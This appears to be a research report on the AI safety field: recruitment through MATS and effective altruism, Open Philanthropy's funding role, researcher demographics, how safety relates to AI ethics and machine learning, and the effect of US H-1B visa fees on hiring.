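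MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses. Of the respondents, 32 said the programme had helped them by improving their skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills was the most common single answer, so MATS's conclusion that alumni named skills less often than contacts and credentials is true only if the other three answers are added together. The respondents were probably more successful than the alumni who didn't reply.

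Many people skip some of these steps. One research manager at MATS spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and changed careers in 2025 after taking BlueDot Impact courses and attending AI Safety Camp. Others start with online videos. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, once surveyed people interested in safety work. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, a person who had worked on the survey estimated from the timing of the replies that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

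### One funder at several stages

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for nearly every stage of this route. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) describes Open Philanthropy's grants for people who want to change careers. Open Philanthropy has also funded doctoral students, London's shared office LISA, the community in Cape Town, and research groups such as Redwood Research. Its calls for proposals, which abergal posted online, cover events and career changes. Transformer reports that a small group of donors linked to effective altruism also funds MATS and ARENA.

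A person could therefore attend an event, change careers, train at a fellowship and join a non-profit, with money from the same funder at each step. That makes the route easier to follow, because the funder can see where people get stuck and pay for what is missing. But the funder's opinion of a research topic can also affect who gets started, trained and hired.

Paper acknowledgements give a rough measure of Open Philanthropy's dominance among philanthropic funders. The tracker of machine learning conferences found 120 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 that credit Open Philanthropy, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, the next highest, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

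Those 120 papers are about 5% of the 2,328 safety papers in the tracker, and about a fifth of the roughly 600 with a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Open Philanthropy is by far the largest philanthropic supporter of published safety research, but most of that research doesn't mention it. Acknowledgements also miss indirect support. A researcher who trained at a programme that Open Philanthropy funded, and now works in an office it pays for, may have no reason to thank it in a paper.

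Few people have decided which technical safety grants Open Philanthropy makes. Three of the staff who handled them left for other roles in 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team* (2023). For a time, one remaining colleague handled the larger grants, including Redwood's, and another handled the smaller ones.

In 2022 a second big funder, the FTX Future Fund, committed large sums to effective altruist causes, including AI safety. The fund was the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which went bankrupt the same year. The grantmaker who had just joined Open Philanthropy's technical safety programme spent several months on emergency grants for groups that had lost this money. The field survived the collapse partly because Open Philanthropy could step in, but no other philanthropic funder of that size was left to do the same for Open Philanthropy's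 own grantees.

### How many researchers came this way

No survey gives a reliable figure for the share of safety researchers who came through effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* says only that many did. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people how and when they had first encountered effective altruist and rationalist ideas. The survey covered a selected group of people who were doing, or interested in, work to protect the long-term future (Rose 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*), so it can help show how such people enter the movement but not how many safety researchers never joined it.

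AE Studio's sample has a similar weakness. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that nearly all respondents came through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so a high share of effective altruists among them would be very weak evidence about the field as a whole.

How common effective altruism is among safety researchers also depends on who counts as one. It is probably a common background among staff at the Berkeley non-profits, but probably much less common among everyone who writes safety papers, since only 16% of the 2026 papers in the tracker have a visible tie to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. University departments now attract safety students on their own. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia had no shortage of students.

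### A community with shared convictions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, people worried about existential risk and AI safety researchers have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: building an online community through forums and careers advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers, and holding prize competitions. They also argue that recruitment and research support each other, because the forums bring in people who already find the central arguments convincing, and these people then write the papers and forecasts that make the arguments more influential.

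The study appeared in a journal issue openly critical of the AI industry. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications. Ahmed presented the argument about AI safety again in a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025).

MATS's records provide some independent support. Applicants to its summer 2026 cohort had to rank a list of AI risks, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. The table comes from MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* and divides applicants into fifths by this score.

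| Agreement with the reference ranking | Average score out of 100 | Share whom mentors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants who agreed most with MATS about the risks were four times as likely to be chosen as those who agreed least. Most of this difference arose before mentors saw the applications, because applicants who agreed less tended to drop out at earlier stages. The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes, hardly mattered. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, counting ties as half, the successful one had taken part in more kinds of activity about 52 or 53 times in 100, and agreed more about the risks 65 times in 100.

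This doesn't prove that MATS rejects good researchers for their opinions. People who have thought hard about AI safety may both give the expected answer and write better applications. A programme meant to reduce catastrophic risk also has good reason to ask whether applicants care about it. MATS considers the question an easy and effective way to screen applicants and recommends keeping it. If other fellowships do the same, people with unusual views about AI risk will find it harder to enter the field, whatever their race or class.

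The community that Ahmed and colleagues describe has seldom replied directly to their argument. When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a commenter complained that the main point was hard to find, and nobody in the short thread disputed the argument. The best counter-argument is in Tech Policy Press, which describes a community whose members come from many countries and disciplines and have differing financial interests in AI. Ahmed and colleagues examine how the community works but don't count its members, so their paper doesn't show how much of the field belongs to it. Their description fits the organisations on McAleese's list much better than it fits a robustness researcher at Tsinghua University.

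### Who answers the Effective Altruism Survey

The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. Of those who stated a gender, 68.8% were men and 26.3% were women. Of those who answered the question on race, 75% were White, 10.3% were Asian and 4.9% identified with two or more races. The median age was 31, and 57% of respondents worked full time.

Many respondents had attended prestigious universities. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one of the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one of the top 200. About a fifth of respondents didn't name one, but even if nobody in that group had attended a top-25 university, the share for the whole sample would be around 24%. The survey team thinks the movement's heavy recruitment at universities such as Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard partly explains these figures.

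The White share of survey respondents fell from 83% in 2018 to 78% in 2022 and 75% in 2024. The movement has probably become somewhat more diverse, since recent joiners are less likely to be White than earlier ones. But 41% fewer people answered the gender question in 2024 than in 2022, so the two surveys may have reached different parts of the movement. Nobody knows the movement's true makeup, and the survey team suspects that less committed members are less likely to reply.

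How people hear about effective altruism seems to affect who joins. 80,000 Hours was the first contact for 22.4% of non-White respondents and 13.4% of White ones. Non-White respondents were also more likely to have first heard of the movement through student and local groups, and White respondents through podcasts. An organisation that recruited mainly through podcasts might therefore attract a higher proportion of White applicants, even if it treated every applicant alike.

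In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (December 2022), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru described effective altruism as "overwhelmingly white" and male, and accused it of driving the research agenda in AI. In that year's survey, 78% of respondents were White and 66% were men, so White men made up between 44% and 66% of the sample. They were clearly the largest group, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong for the membership as a whole. The description may fit the movement's leaders and funders better, but the survey has no separate figures for them.

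### Safety researchers' age, race and education

There is much less direct evidence about safety researchers. Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. They were younger than most effective altruists, but the survey was posted on a forum and may have reached few senior researchers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* describes MATS fellows as diverse in age and formal qualifications, and reports that in practice applicants need to have finished some research to get in.

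Data on race are poor. MATS collected none for cohort 6.0, and much is missing for cohort 9.0. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* says that results for the other cohorts are hard to interpret because the groups are small. For example, if four of 50 applicants from one racial group pass, the pass rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, so MATS could easily miss a serious disadvantage.

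The field's demographics also depend heavily on how the field is defined. Data from the Effective Altruism Survey and MATS mostly cover the English-speaking community. A profile that included the Chinese and Indian authors from ETO's broad count would have a much larger Asian share than one based on Berkeley and London.

MATS has better records on education. The table shows the share of applicants at each level, taken from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, with totals added.

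| Cohort | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The figures for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%, so a quarter of its applicants are missing from the table. The other totals differ from 100% by a point or two, which could be due to rounding and a few blank answers.

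MATS's written summary also contradicts its own figures. It describes a growing share of applicants with bachelor's degrees and a slow trend towards fewer formal qualifications, but in the table the bachelor's share falls from 44% to 35% and the doctoral share rises in every cohort up to 9.0. The doctoral share then drops suddenly in cohort 10.0, and the summary is right about doctorates only if that drop is real.

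That drop probably comes from a change in how MATS recorded education. Cohort 9.0 had about 360 applicants at doctoral level, while cohort 10.0, with 70% more applicants, had only about 180. MATS may have stopped counting people who were still working on a doctorate. This can change the result a lot, because in winter 2023–24, 28% of the fellows had a doctorate or were studying for one, but only 10% had finished. If all the missing applicants to cohort 10.0 were counted as doctoral, the share would be 33%, and the upward trend would have continued.

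Safety researchers are clearly well educated, but we can't tell from the latest cohort whether qualifications are becoming more or less important. For a project at the non-profit Nonlinear, a writer interviewed safety researchers about their careers and found that all of them had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, most often computer science or mathematics. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and all had succeeded in entering the field.

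### Class

Nobody has good data on the class background of safety researchers. MATS's analyses of its applicant pool cover gender, race, education and whether applicants are still students, but a degree is weak evidence of class background. The best figures come from effective altruism and are six years old.

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 17.2% of respondents were the first generation of their family to go to university. The figure was 11.5% for those living in the United States and 20.5% for those in Britain. Among American students in 2011–12, 33% had parents who hadn't gone to college. Rethink Priorities warns against reading too much into this gap, because the American share has been falling, the share differs between countries, and some respondents who live in America studied elsewhere.

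Harvard is a closer comparison, because so many effective altruists went to elite universities. About 15% of Harvard students are the first in their family to attend university. The American respondents' 11.5% is a little below Harvard's figure and far below the national one. Much of the class gap may therefore arise in elite university admissions, before students meet any effective altruist group.

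In the same survey, only a small minority of respondents said that money or unstable work had often or always been a major worry in their childhood homes. Rethink Priorities had no comparable answers from the general population, and the question partly measures how anxious a person is. When a reader of the 2024 results asked for questions on income and financial security, the survey team agreed that these would be interesting to include.

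The pay people would accept is an indirect clue to their financial circumstances. After its summer 2023 round, MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have taken part for free. Some explained that they had savings, other funding or a job to return to. MATS used the answers to justify cutting its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, about $4,800 a month, which let it take roughly 18 more people.

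For a fixed budget, that was a reasonable choice. But as MATS pointed out, the question went only to people who had been able to take part. Someone who supported a parent or had large debts might have needed more than $40 an hour, and so would never have become an alumnus. MATS also heard of one person who hadn't applied because the stipend was too low. A better test would be to ask everyone who abandons an application whether money was the reason.

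### Inheritance or a common source

AI safety researchers and effective altruists are both mostly male, fairly young and highly educated. The field may have inherited this makeup from effective altruism, which recruited and funded many safety researchers. Or both groups may draw on the same pool of people with technical degrees from leading universities, in which case they would resemble each other even if effective altruism had never recruited anyone into AI safety.

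The gender ratio among alignment researchers suggests that the field didn't simply inherit its makeup from effective altruism. AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists as well as the alignment researchers, and found two men for every woman among the effective altruists and almost nine among the alignment researchers. The two groups also differed in age and politics. Most of the effective altruists were over 30, and about 80% were politically progressive, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers.

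AE Studio aimed its survey of effective altruists at people who didn't work on technical alignment. This excluded the members who had moved into the field, which probably made effective altruists and alignment researchers look more different than they are. The members who move into the field may also be atypical of the movement. In the 2024 survey, men were more likely than women to choose research as their main way of having an impact, while women more often chose work such as community building and communication.

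A headcount by gender can't distinguish between the two explanations. If half of all safety researchers came through effective altruism, where 26% of people are women, and half came from software engineering, where about 20% are, women would make up about 23% of the field. If all of them came from software engineering, the figure would be about 20%. No existing survey of safety researchers is precise enough to detect a difference of three percentage points.

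Race might be a better test. Only a tenth of respondents to the 2024 survey were Asian, compared with a much larger share of students in American computer science departments. Recruitment through the movement would be the likelier explanation if safety researchers in America resembled the survey's respondents, and the common source would be likelier if they resembled computer science graduates. This comparison needs a reliable racial breakdown of the field, which doesn't exist.

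Both explanations can be true. Effective altruist groups have recruited heavily at elite universities, so a student may need to get into Oxford before meeting the group that leads to a safety career. The movement's effect then depends on what these people would have done without it. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have been doing without the programme. About 37% expected to do alignment research anyway, with or without a mentor, and 21% expected to work at a technology company on something else. The answers suggest that the fellowship brought in some people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, but they don't show who first interested the fellows in AI safety.

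To test whether recruitment through effective altruism skews the field's demographics, researchers could list all safety authors and staff and ask each person whether they met effective altruism before or after becoming interested in AI risk. They could then compare the two groups among people with the same degree from the same university. If those who came through the movement were whiter, richer or more often male than the others, recruitment would be adding its own bias. If the two groups were similar, the universities would be a better place to look for the cause.

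MATS comes closest to having such data, because it asks applicants about their education, gender, race and earlier safety activities. In cohort 10.0, however, a fault in the form swapped the follow-up questions on courses and research programmes, so the record of which ones people attended is unreliable for anyone who selected only one of the two. The autumn 2026 cohort is the first chance to collect these answers properly, and MATS could easily add a question about parents' education.

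## AI safety, AI ethics and machine learning compared

Whether the makeup of AI safety is unusual depends on which field it is compared with. Machine learning is the wider field that builds and studies AI systems, and many safety researchers trained in it. Like AI safety, AI ethics tries to prevent harm from AI, but it draws more on law and the social sciences.

### The available figures

The best recent sample of machine learning researchers comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a survey on whether AI could ever feel or perceive anything. In May 2024 the survey team emailed a random selection of people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The email didn't reveal the topic, so the survey shouldn't over-represent people interested in machine consciousness. But only 582 of the 9,407 people who received the email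 took part (6.2%).

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers who work on safe or ethical AI and interviewed 17 of them. It recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring the safety and ethics communities together.

AI ethics has no comparable survey. Its two main conferences are FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) recorded author affiliations for 128 FAccT papers.

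The table sets these figures beside those for AI safety. "Safety and ethics" means Bo's sample, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Measure | Community | Figure | Source | Year of data | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | AI safety | 84% men, about nine men per woman | Berg and colleagues | 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers |
| Gender | AI ethics | – | – | – | – |
| Gender | Machine learning | 85.3% men, 10.4% women | Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | 502 authors |
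| Gender | Safety and ethics | – | – | – | – |
| Region | AI safety | Bay Area 59%, Britain 29% | McAleese | 2025 | 347 FTEs at the 14 largest technical organisations, by headquarters |
| Region | AI ethics | 20 countries, 13 of them Western | Septiandri and colleagues | 2018–2022 | 519 authors of 128 FAccT papers |
| Region | Machine learning | North America 45.2%, Europe 33.0%, Asia 18.1%, Africa 0.2% | Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | 540 authors |
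| Region | Safety and ethics | North America 47%, Europe 44% | Bo and colleagues | 2026 | 93 researchers |
| Discipline | AI safety | – | – | – | – |
| Discipline | AI ethics | – | – | – | – |
| Discipline | Machine learning | – | – | – | – |
| Discipline | Safety and ethics | Technical 34%, sociotechnical 28%, governance 27%, philosophical 11% | Bo and colleagues | 2026 | 93 researchers |
| Employer | AI safety | Universities about 22%, three frontier labs 14% | McAleese | 2025 | 604 technical FTEs |
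| Employer | AI ethics | – | – | – | – |
| Employer | Machine learning | Academia 78.3%, industry 17.5% | Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | 538 authors |
| Employer | Safety and ethics | Academia 71%, non-profits 19%, industry 8%, government 2% | Bo and colleagues | 2026 | 93 researchers |

AI safety has about nine men per woman, and machine learning, the field most technical safety researchers come from, has about eight. The safety sample is too small to show whether the ratios really differ. The share of men is much lower among MATS applicants than in either group.

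The gender ratio differs much more between machine learning and the closely related field of language processing. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at language-processing conferences, about 5% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 67% were men and 25% were women, or fewer than three men per woman. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) found nearly identical shares among 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and other fields. The gender ratio in a sample of safety researchers could therefore depend a good deal on which of these technical fields they came from.

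Safety researchers may be slightly younger than machine learning researchers. In the machine learning sample, 59.5% were aged 26 to 35 and 8.7% were younger, while most of Berg's respondents were under 30. But 42% of the machine learning researchers who gave their academic rank were doctoral students, so they are a young group too.

Where researchers live can differ greatly from where they come from. In the machine learning sample, 265 people came from Asia but only 98 lived there, so at least 167 (63%) had moved away. Only one respondent lived in Africa.

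Surveys may also miss many people who work in Asia. Only 8% of Michael's respondents were in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with 26% of the members of the main language-processing association, while Americans were heavily over-represented. Michael and colleagues suspected that they had relied too much on Twitter and their own contacts. Dreksler and colleagues avoided that problem by emailing randomly chosen authors, but so few replied that their figure of 18.1% for Asia could still be too low.

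The contrast in employers comes largely from the counting methods. McAleese started from organisations, while Dreksler and colleagues started from published papers, which academics have the most reason to write. Safety would probably look much more academic in a survey of people who had published safety papers.

The difference in non-profit employment is more convincing. Non-profits employed 6 of the 538 machine learning researchers (1%) and 18 of Bo's 93 (19%), and they make up much of McAleese's list.

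### What is known about AI ethics

The best-known figure about FAccT is easy to misread because it describes the people whom the papers studied, not the people who wrote them. Septiandri and colleagues found that 84% of the 128 papers relied entirely on data about people in Western countries, and 63% on data about Americans alone. Most of the papers used only ready-made datasets, and the most popular ones were American. Researchers who ran their own interviews or surveys drew on a slightly wider range of countries.

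*Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) compared the race of authors at two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, with that of authors at traditional computer science conferences. White authors were more common at the ethics conferences, while Black authors were about equally represented at both kinds of conference. *Blooming in Muddy Waters* (Tafesse), a year-long study of the experiences of people of colour at three AI ethics conferences, concluded that scholars of colour had done much to set the field's research agenda but remained under-represented among the participants.

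These findings count against a simple contrast between a white safety field and a diverse ethics field. They don't show which field is whiter, because nobody has reliable data on race in AI safety.

Conference organisers could fill most of the gaps in the ethics rows by adding a few optional questions to their registration forms. FAccT expected more than 500 people in Athens in 2025, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). Their answers would make a larger sample than any survey of safety researchers has had.

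### How much discipline explains

FAccT invites work from law, the social sciences, the humanities and policy as well as computer science and statistics, according to ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers*. This mix of fields could make FAccT authors look very different from safety researchers even if both communities treated everyone alike.

An AI ethics conference could have about twice the share of women that a safety conference has, even if the computer scientists at both were equally likely to be women. In a survey for the AI Index (2021), an annual report on AI, women held 16% of tenure-track computer science posts at several universities. Suppose women were also 16% of the computer scientists at each conference. If only computer scientists attended the safety conference, 16% of its authors would be women. If half the authors at the ethics conference came from law and social science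 instead, and half of that group were women, women would be 33% of all its authors.

*Computer Science Communities* (Cheong, Leins and Coghlan, 2021) examined about 20,000 research records with some 500,000 names. Its preliminary results supported the idea that women's share of researchers also differs within computing, between areas such as security, computer vision and human-computer interaction. A fair comparison would therefore match people by subfield rather than treat computer scientists as one group.

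The same reasoning might explain Acuna and Liang's results. Nearly half of the machine learning sample came from Asia. If law and social science departments in Western universities recruit fewer people from Asia, adding their staff to a conference would raise its share of white authors. The scarcity of Black authors at both kinds of conference is unsurprising, since the AI Index reports that only 2.4% of new AI doctorates among US residents in 2019 went to African Americans.

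Discipline therefore probably explains a large part of any demographic difference between safety and ethics, but nobody can calculate how much. Bo and colleagues sorted their respondents by research area but didn't ask about gender. Data on both would have allowed a rough test, though with only 32 technical researchers.

Adjusting for discipline could also hide unfair treatment. One of Bo's interviewees, who worked in a highly theoretical group, avoided studies with human participants for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". If such attitudes affect which subjects women choose, a comparison within each subject will leave out part of the attitudes' effect.

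### How safety and ethics split

Early AI safety researchers worried about machines that did not yet exist, while AI ethics grew out of harm that algorithms were already doing. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) traces the urgency of AI ethics to failures in areas such as criminal justice and to landmark studies, including one by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on race and gender bias in commercial face analysis. The FAccT and AIES conferences both started in 2018 and gave ethics research its own places to publish, but safety researchers had no such conference.

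Safety and ethics researchers tend to explain failures differently. If a hiring model rejects qualified women, a safety researcher might say that its designers gave it the wrong objective. An ethics researcher might ask whose past decisions the model learned from, who chose to automate hiring, and how a rejected applicant could appeal.

Roytburg and Miller identify two arguments that make cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics harder. Critics of AI safety argue that its focus on extinction takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now, while critics of AI ethics argue that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on.

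The first argument depends on where money and attention would otherwise go. A donor who gives to AI safety because of the risk of extinction might otherwise give to pandemic prevention rather than to research on biased hiring. Competition for lawmakers' and journalists' attention is more plausible, though hard to measure. The second argument is too sweeping, because ethics researchers have produced practical tools such as bias audits and standard documents that describe a model or dataset.

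### How often they write together

Roytburg and Miller tested the split with a network of 4,564 authors, each with at least two papers in their collection of conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They linked any two people who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of the links were between people in the same community, compared with the roughly half expected if authors had chosen co-authors at random.

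The 83.1% figure probably describes fewer than half of the authors, because it seems to leave out every link with a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller classed 27% of authors as purely safety, 22% as purely ethics and 51% as mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stayed within their own community. If mixed authors are left out, these percentages imply about 36 links between safety and ethics authors, and 77 between two ethics authors, for every 100 between two safety authors. Of these 213 links, 177 are within a community, which is 83.1%.

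People who write only on safety rarely coauthor papers with people who write only on ethics, but about half of the regular authors have published on both. That share may be an overestimate, because an author needs only a single paper with one keyword from each list to be counted as publishing on both, and the lists contain closely related terms, such as "interpretability" for safety and "transparency" for ethics.

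Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on very few people, but this is mostly a feature of the whole network and has little to do with the divide. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, and the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

The two groups are also not far apart when indirect links are counted. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected. This is less than the 21.5% expected by chance, but slightly more than the 15.0% for pairs of two ethics authors.

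### How often they discuss each other

AI safety and AI ethics papers rarely discuss each other's field in depth. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 ethics papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 labs and researchers. A language model with access to the full text of all but 19 papers scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas.

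| Type of engagement | Papers |
|---|---|
| Little or none | 95.4% |
| Placed the two fields' concerns side by side | 72 papers |
| Combined them to address a shared problem | 59 papers |
| Attacked the other field's approach | 32 papers |

The 95.4% is weaker evidence of hostility than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this category "disengagement" and define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the conflict, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on protecting an image classifier from tampering has little reason to discuss ethics, and most specialised papers in any science ignore neighbouring fields. The scoring was also difficult. The model's scores and the researchers' agreed only moderately at first, and agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

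Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to openly attack the other side, but only 1.5% did so. The quarrel is much more visible in essays such as Gebru's than in research papers. Most authors don't mention the other field (75% in ethics and 60% in safety).

The two fields overlap most often on human values. About 31% of the 59 papers that combined them dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. A typical paper might use a safety method for training a model on people's preferences and examine whose preferences the model should follow. None of the 59 dealt with robustness to attack, which was the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

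### Merging or drifting apart

IASEAI is the clearest attempt to merge the safety and ethics communities. Its conference brings them together, but so far not on equal terms. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence" there, and another interviewee said that attempts to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller pointed out that the conference's call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

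People who do attend may disagree less than the public argument suggests. Bo's respondents rated the danger of four possible harms, and their ratings differed little between disciplines. Overall, they considered biased decisions, a typical concern of AI ethics, and human extinction, a typical concern of AI safety, more serious than the loss of programming skills or of minority languages. But people who go to a conference on "safe and ethical AI" are probably unusually sympathetic to both fields.

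Working habits have changed less. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area, but technical researchers collaborated outside their own area significantly less than governance or social researchers did. Some interviewees blamed practical obstacles. One philosopher found it hard to meet experts on how people use AI, and several junior researchers had supervisors who discouraged work with human participants.

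Research topics are moving between AI safety and AI ethics in both directions. Ethics conferences now publish papers on how users get around a chatbot's safeguards, which used to be mainly a safety topic. In official work, however, the two fields have moved further apart, because the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026.

The split is also weaker outside the main hubs, for example in the broad safety programmes in India and at the University of Cape Town. If more of the field's growth comes from such places, safety and ethics could merge there even if safety researchers in Berkeley and ethics researchers at FAccT don't reach any agreement.

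No study yet shows whether researchers in the two fields are writing together more often. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, and Roytburg and Miller combined six years of papers in one network. A separate network for each year would show the trend, but the analysis would have to account for the many newcomers to safety, who have written fewer papers and so have had less chance to write on both subjects.

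## Visas, relocation and remote work

People outside the main hubs can join AI safety research by moving to one or working remotely. Foreigners who move to the Bay Area for a permanent job usually need a work visa, most often an H-1B. In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications.

### How an H-1B works

The H-1B lets an American employer hire a foreign professional for a job that requires a degree in a specific field. Congress limits new visas to 85,000 a year, 20,000 of them for people with a graduate degree from an American university. Demand is much higher, so each spring employers register the people they want to hire and the government holds a lottery. If a registration is selected, the employer may file a petition, and the person can start work once the immigration agency, USCIS, approves it.

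The Hoover Institution's *Who wins the H-1B lottery?* reports that about one in five registrations led to an approved petition in the lotteries for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. This figure understates the chances of someone with a single firm job offer, because several employers could register the same person, and that person usually ended up with only one petition. The government selected 32% of registrations and approved nearly 97% of the petitions employers then filed. A researcher with one committed employer therefore had about a 31% chance in any one year and about a two-in-three chance over three years.

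Foreign graduates of American universities can often try for a work visa several times, because student visa rules have let science graduates work for up to three years after their degree. An engineer applying from Nairobi would have to wait abroad between attempts, and a small employer may not be able to hold a job open for that long.

The government has since changed the lottery to draw people rather than registrations, and from fiscal year 2027 it gives better-paid jobs a higher chance of selection. This should help frontier labs and hurt start-ups that pay less for similar work.

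Universities and research organisations are exempt from the cap, so they can hire at any time of year without entering the lottery. A safety non-profit can qualify if research is a fundamental part of its work. A group that mainly runs courses, shared offices or campaigns may have to use the lottery.

India accounts for 67% of the approved H-1B petitions in the Hoover Institution's data and China for 15%. Changes to the visa therefore affect far more people from India than from Kenya.

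### Who owes the $100,000

The fee applies to new petitions filed after 21 September 2025, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025). The employer pays it, on top of the usual $2,000 to $5,000.

According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, official guidance exempts renewals and people who already hold a valid H-1B from the fee. The guidance also exempts people in the United States on another visa, such as a student visa, if USCIS approves their change of status. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg adds that they must stay in the country until USCIS decides. The fee therefore applies mainly to people hired from abroad.

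The government can also waive the fee in the national interest for a person, a company or a whole industry, so in theory it could exempt every frontier lab. But USCIS says exceptions must be "extraordinarily rare", and one condition is that no American worker is available for the job. A lab could probably meet that condition more easily for a well-known interpretability researcher than for a recent graduate.

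### The fee in court

Under the rulings so far, employers don't have to pay the fee in December 2026. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, finding that the president's broad power to restrict entry to the country covered the fee. But in June 2026 another federal judge, Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts, sided with 20 states and struck it down. He held that the fee was a tax Congress had not authorised, and that the government had skipped the public consultation required before making such a rule.

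For a few weeks, employers could hardly plan. Within days of the ruling, a temporary pause of it let the government charge the fee again, according to the University of Michigan's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026). On 24 July, an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the ruling any longer (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Four days later, USCIS agreed to stop collecting the fee but said it planned to resume if the courts lifted the order, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Federal Court Cases* (2026).

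The fee could return if the government persuades the Supreme Court to suspend Sorokin's ruling or wins its appeal in Boston. The law firm Fredrikson doesn't expect a final decision in that appeal until 2027. The Chamber of Commerce has appealed against the Washington ruling, so a second appeals court will consider the question. President Trump has extended the original order to 21 September 2027, as The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reports.

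The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a permanent fee that doesn't depend on the president's order. Its draft regulation, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual cap. The table compares the two fees.

| Employer and new H-1B worker | Original fee, if the courts restore it | Proposed permanent fee |
|---|---|---|
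| Lab, hiring from abroad | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Lab, hiring a foreign student already in the US | None | $103,265 |
| University or exempt research non-profit, hiring from abroad | $100,000 | None |
| University or exempt research non-profit, hiring a foreign student already in the US | None | None |

The proposed fee would be much better for universities and research non-profits, but worse for foreign students who hope to join a lab or a start-up. DHS says the new fee would be added to all other payments. If both fees were in force, a lab could owe $203,265 for one person from abroad.

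### Why a lab can cope better than a non-profit

Koskinen put the cost of an entry-level safety post in the United States at $105,000 to $140,000, so the original fee would raise the first-year cost of such a hire by 71% to 95%. A frontier lab can pay that for someone it badly wants, but a non-profit with five staff may need a new grant.

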